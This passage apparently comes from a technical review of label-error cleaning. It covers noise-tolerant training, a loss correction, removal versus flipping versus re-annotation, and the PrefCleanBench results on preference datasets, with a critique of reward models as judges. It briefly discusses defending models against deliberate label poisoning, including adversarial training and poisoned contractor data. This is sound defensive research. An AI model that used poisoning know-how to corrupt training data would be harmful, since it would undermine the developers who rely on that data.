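It also does worse on examples that people find hard. On one set of images, it found 39% of the wrong labels where at least 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, but at most 18% where fewer had. Its results were also weaker on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72, and the paper includes no retraining experiments on text. One practical advantage over re-annotation is that the owner of private data can send an auditor a few numbers per example, so nobody outside has to read the examples.

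### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods don't correct the labels but change how the model learns from them. Pickler and colleagues describe two that rely on loss. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix also trains two networks, but it treats the high-loss examples as unlabelled, so the model can still learn from their content.

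Another approach corrects the loss itself. If random slips flip a known share η of labels between two classes, training can use

corrected loss = ((1 − η) × loss for the existing label − η × loss for the other label)/(1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss for the true label. When η is 10%, the existing label gets a weight of 1.125 and the other label a weight of −0.125. The correction adds no information except an assumption about how errors arise, and that assumption has to be right. A correction for 10% random errors won't help where an attacker has flipped most of the labels in a group.

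*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes a way to prepare a model for deliberately flipped labels. In each round of training, a simulated attacker flips a few labels, chosen at random from those with the most influence on the model, and the model then updates on the altered data. The model learns to depend less on any single label. In the paper's tests, it kept more of its accuracy than the alternatives as the number of poisoned labels grew.

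None of these methods is designed to give maintainers a corrected dataset, so wrong labels in a test set would still distort its results, and a contractor who supplied poisoned data might go unnoticed.

### Removing, flipping or re-annotating

After a screen has flagged some labels, maintainers can remove the examples, flip the labels or have annotators look at the examples again. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of the 10,000 requests. The table compares the errors left in two cases. In the first, 75% of the flagged labels are wrong, roughly what the best detector achieved on data with a similar error rate. In the second, 51% are wrong, as in the study by Northcutt and colleagues.

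| Action | Requests left | Errors left at 75% | Errors left at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 9,000 | 250 (2.8%) | 490 (5.4%) |
| Flip | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 980 (9.8%) |
| Majority of three re-annotators | 10,000 | 354 (3.5%) | 594 (5.9%) |
| Perfect relabelling | 10,000 | 250 (2.5%) | 490 (4.9%) |

Flipping flagged labels is much more sensitive to false alarms than the other actions. Removing flagged examples leaves a slightly smaller share of errors than using three ordinary re-annotators, and it costs nothing. But it discards 250 to 490 correctly labelled requests, many of which will be hard or unusual. Re-annotation is therefore most valuable when examples are scarce or the flagged ones are important, such as dangerous requests with unusual wording.

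### PrefCleanBench

The largest comparison of removal and flipping uses preference data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built PrefCleanBench, which applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets. They trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimisation.

The methods differ in where their evidence comes from:

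- GPT-4o scores both responses, and a label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher.
- Six public reward models vote on each label. One rule requires all six to reject it and another requires a majority, which means at least four.
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself score the responses, and the labels they support least count as wrong.
- Two methods ignore the labels and keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety.
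- Three methods measure how much a prompt helps a model predict a response. One looks only at the preferred response, and the others compare the two responses.

A separate reward model then scored the responses of each trained model. The table shows the average scores.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
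| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
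| Models trained on the dataset, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts only | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt's help with preferred response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in prompt's help, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difference in prompt's help, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the labels that a majority of the six reward models rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. This method is in effect blind re-annotation by AI, since the reward models score the responses without seeing the existing label. It did better than removal based on models trained on the suspect data, which suggests that outside information helps.

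Five of the methods have one version that removes suspect examples and another that flips their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 examples that the majority had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected examples had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any data about them. Flipping a label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and some of the rejected labels were right, so flipping them would make them wrong.

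Nahum and colleagues found that flipping labels worked better than removing examples, but they flipped a label only when the models predicted a different one with high confidence. Flipping suits sound examples with a clearly wrong label, while removal is safer when the example itself may be faulty.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results look odd, however. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every label that a majority rejected, which includes those same labels, raised it to 8.48. Chance may explain part of this, because the benchmark includes no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The low score for flipping labels (3.18) is therefore weak evidence that flipping itself lowered the score.

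The benchmark also lacks a control that removes random examples. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts, less than 4% of Anthropic-HH, raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72 without checking any labels, so some of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts or a smaller dataset.

Majority removal usually kept its advantage over no cleaning with other training algorithms and base models. It did better in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model. All five failures with other base models were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

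### Is a reward model a fair judge?

Cleaning data with reward models removes comparisons that conflict with those models' preferences. A language model trained on the remaining data will probably learn those preferences more strongly, and a similar reward model may then score it higher even if people see no improvement. Yeh and Li used a judge that was not one of the six reward models, but earlier sections showed that separate models often make the same errors.

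Of two other reward models used as judges, one ranked majority removal first on all four datasets. The other ranked it first on only two, and scored it slightly lower than no cleaning on UltraFeedback (0.560 against 0.563).

GPT-4o took no part in the voting, so its judgements are a more independent check. It compared each cleaned model's responses with the uncleaned model's on 200 prompts. The model cleaned by majority removal won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, but it came first only on HelpSteer2, and the model trained on complex prompts did slightly better on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. Because ties count as successes, a cleaned model only as good as the uncleaned one would score above 50%, so 65% may reflect only a small improvement.

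GPT-4o showed no clear preference for models trained on data it had cleaned, which won or tied only 49% of the time on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judges on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts. Based on all the judges' results, majority removal probably led to a real improvement on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but an improvement on UltraFeedback is doubtful. We can't tell from these results how many of the removed labels were wrong, because the datasets have no answer key.

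### Costs and combinations

Cleaning the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic-HH cost about $350 with GPT-4o. With the six reward models, it took less than six hours on four high-end GPUs. Three human labels per comparison would cost about $7,200 at the earlier price of 1.5 cents per judgement, and probably more, because annotators would have to read two long responses each time.

| Method | Cost | New information | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Evidence from retrained models |
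|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Several extra training runs | Little | Scattered errors | Consistent errors | Large gains on images, none in one small test on text |
| Neighbour check | One pass through a model | Outside knowledge of which examples are similar | Stray labels among similar examples | Groups that are mostly mislabelled | Up to 6% better than an earlier neighbour method, with a classifier added |
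| Loss during training | Almost none | Little | Labels the model learns late | Errors it learns early | Gains on images with final loss, none in one small test on text with an average over training |
| Gradients | Seconds to minutes | Little | Errors the model has memorised | Errors on hard examples, many errors in text | Large gains on images, untested on text |
| Noise-tolerant training | One or two training runs | An assumption about the errors | Lists none, but limits harm from random ones | Concentrated errors, if the method assumes random ones | Mixed on preference data |
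| Vote of reward models | Hours on several GPUs | The models' own training | Labels most of the models reject | Mistakes the models share | Higher scores on four preference datasets with removal |
| Blind re-annotation by people | Several paid labels per example | Fresh judgements | Flipped labels, consistent errors | Mistakes people share, poison with correct labels | Gains in simulations such as active label cleaning |

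Researchers have tested several of these methods together. Northcutt and colleagues combined confident learning with human votes, but evaluated the labels rather than models retrained on them. The MedCalc-Bench review followed an automated audit with blind recalculation by the same model, and did include retraining. Nguyen and colleagues combined a neighbour check with a classifier, without a human check.

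PrefCleanBench also tested cleaning combined with rDPO, a noise-tolerant version of direct preference optimisation that uses a corrected loss like the one above. Majority removal improved rDPO on all four datasets, so cleaning still helped when training was noise-tolerant. Even with cleaned data, rDPO scored below ordinary direct preference optimisation on uncleaned data every time, although Yeh and Li may not have tuned its settings.

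None of these studies had people re-annotate flagged examples and then compared the retrained model with models trained after removing those same examples or flipping their labels. Almost all the direct evidence for choosing between re-annotating, removing and flipping therefore comes from cleaning done by AI models.
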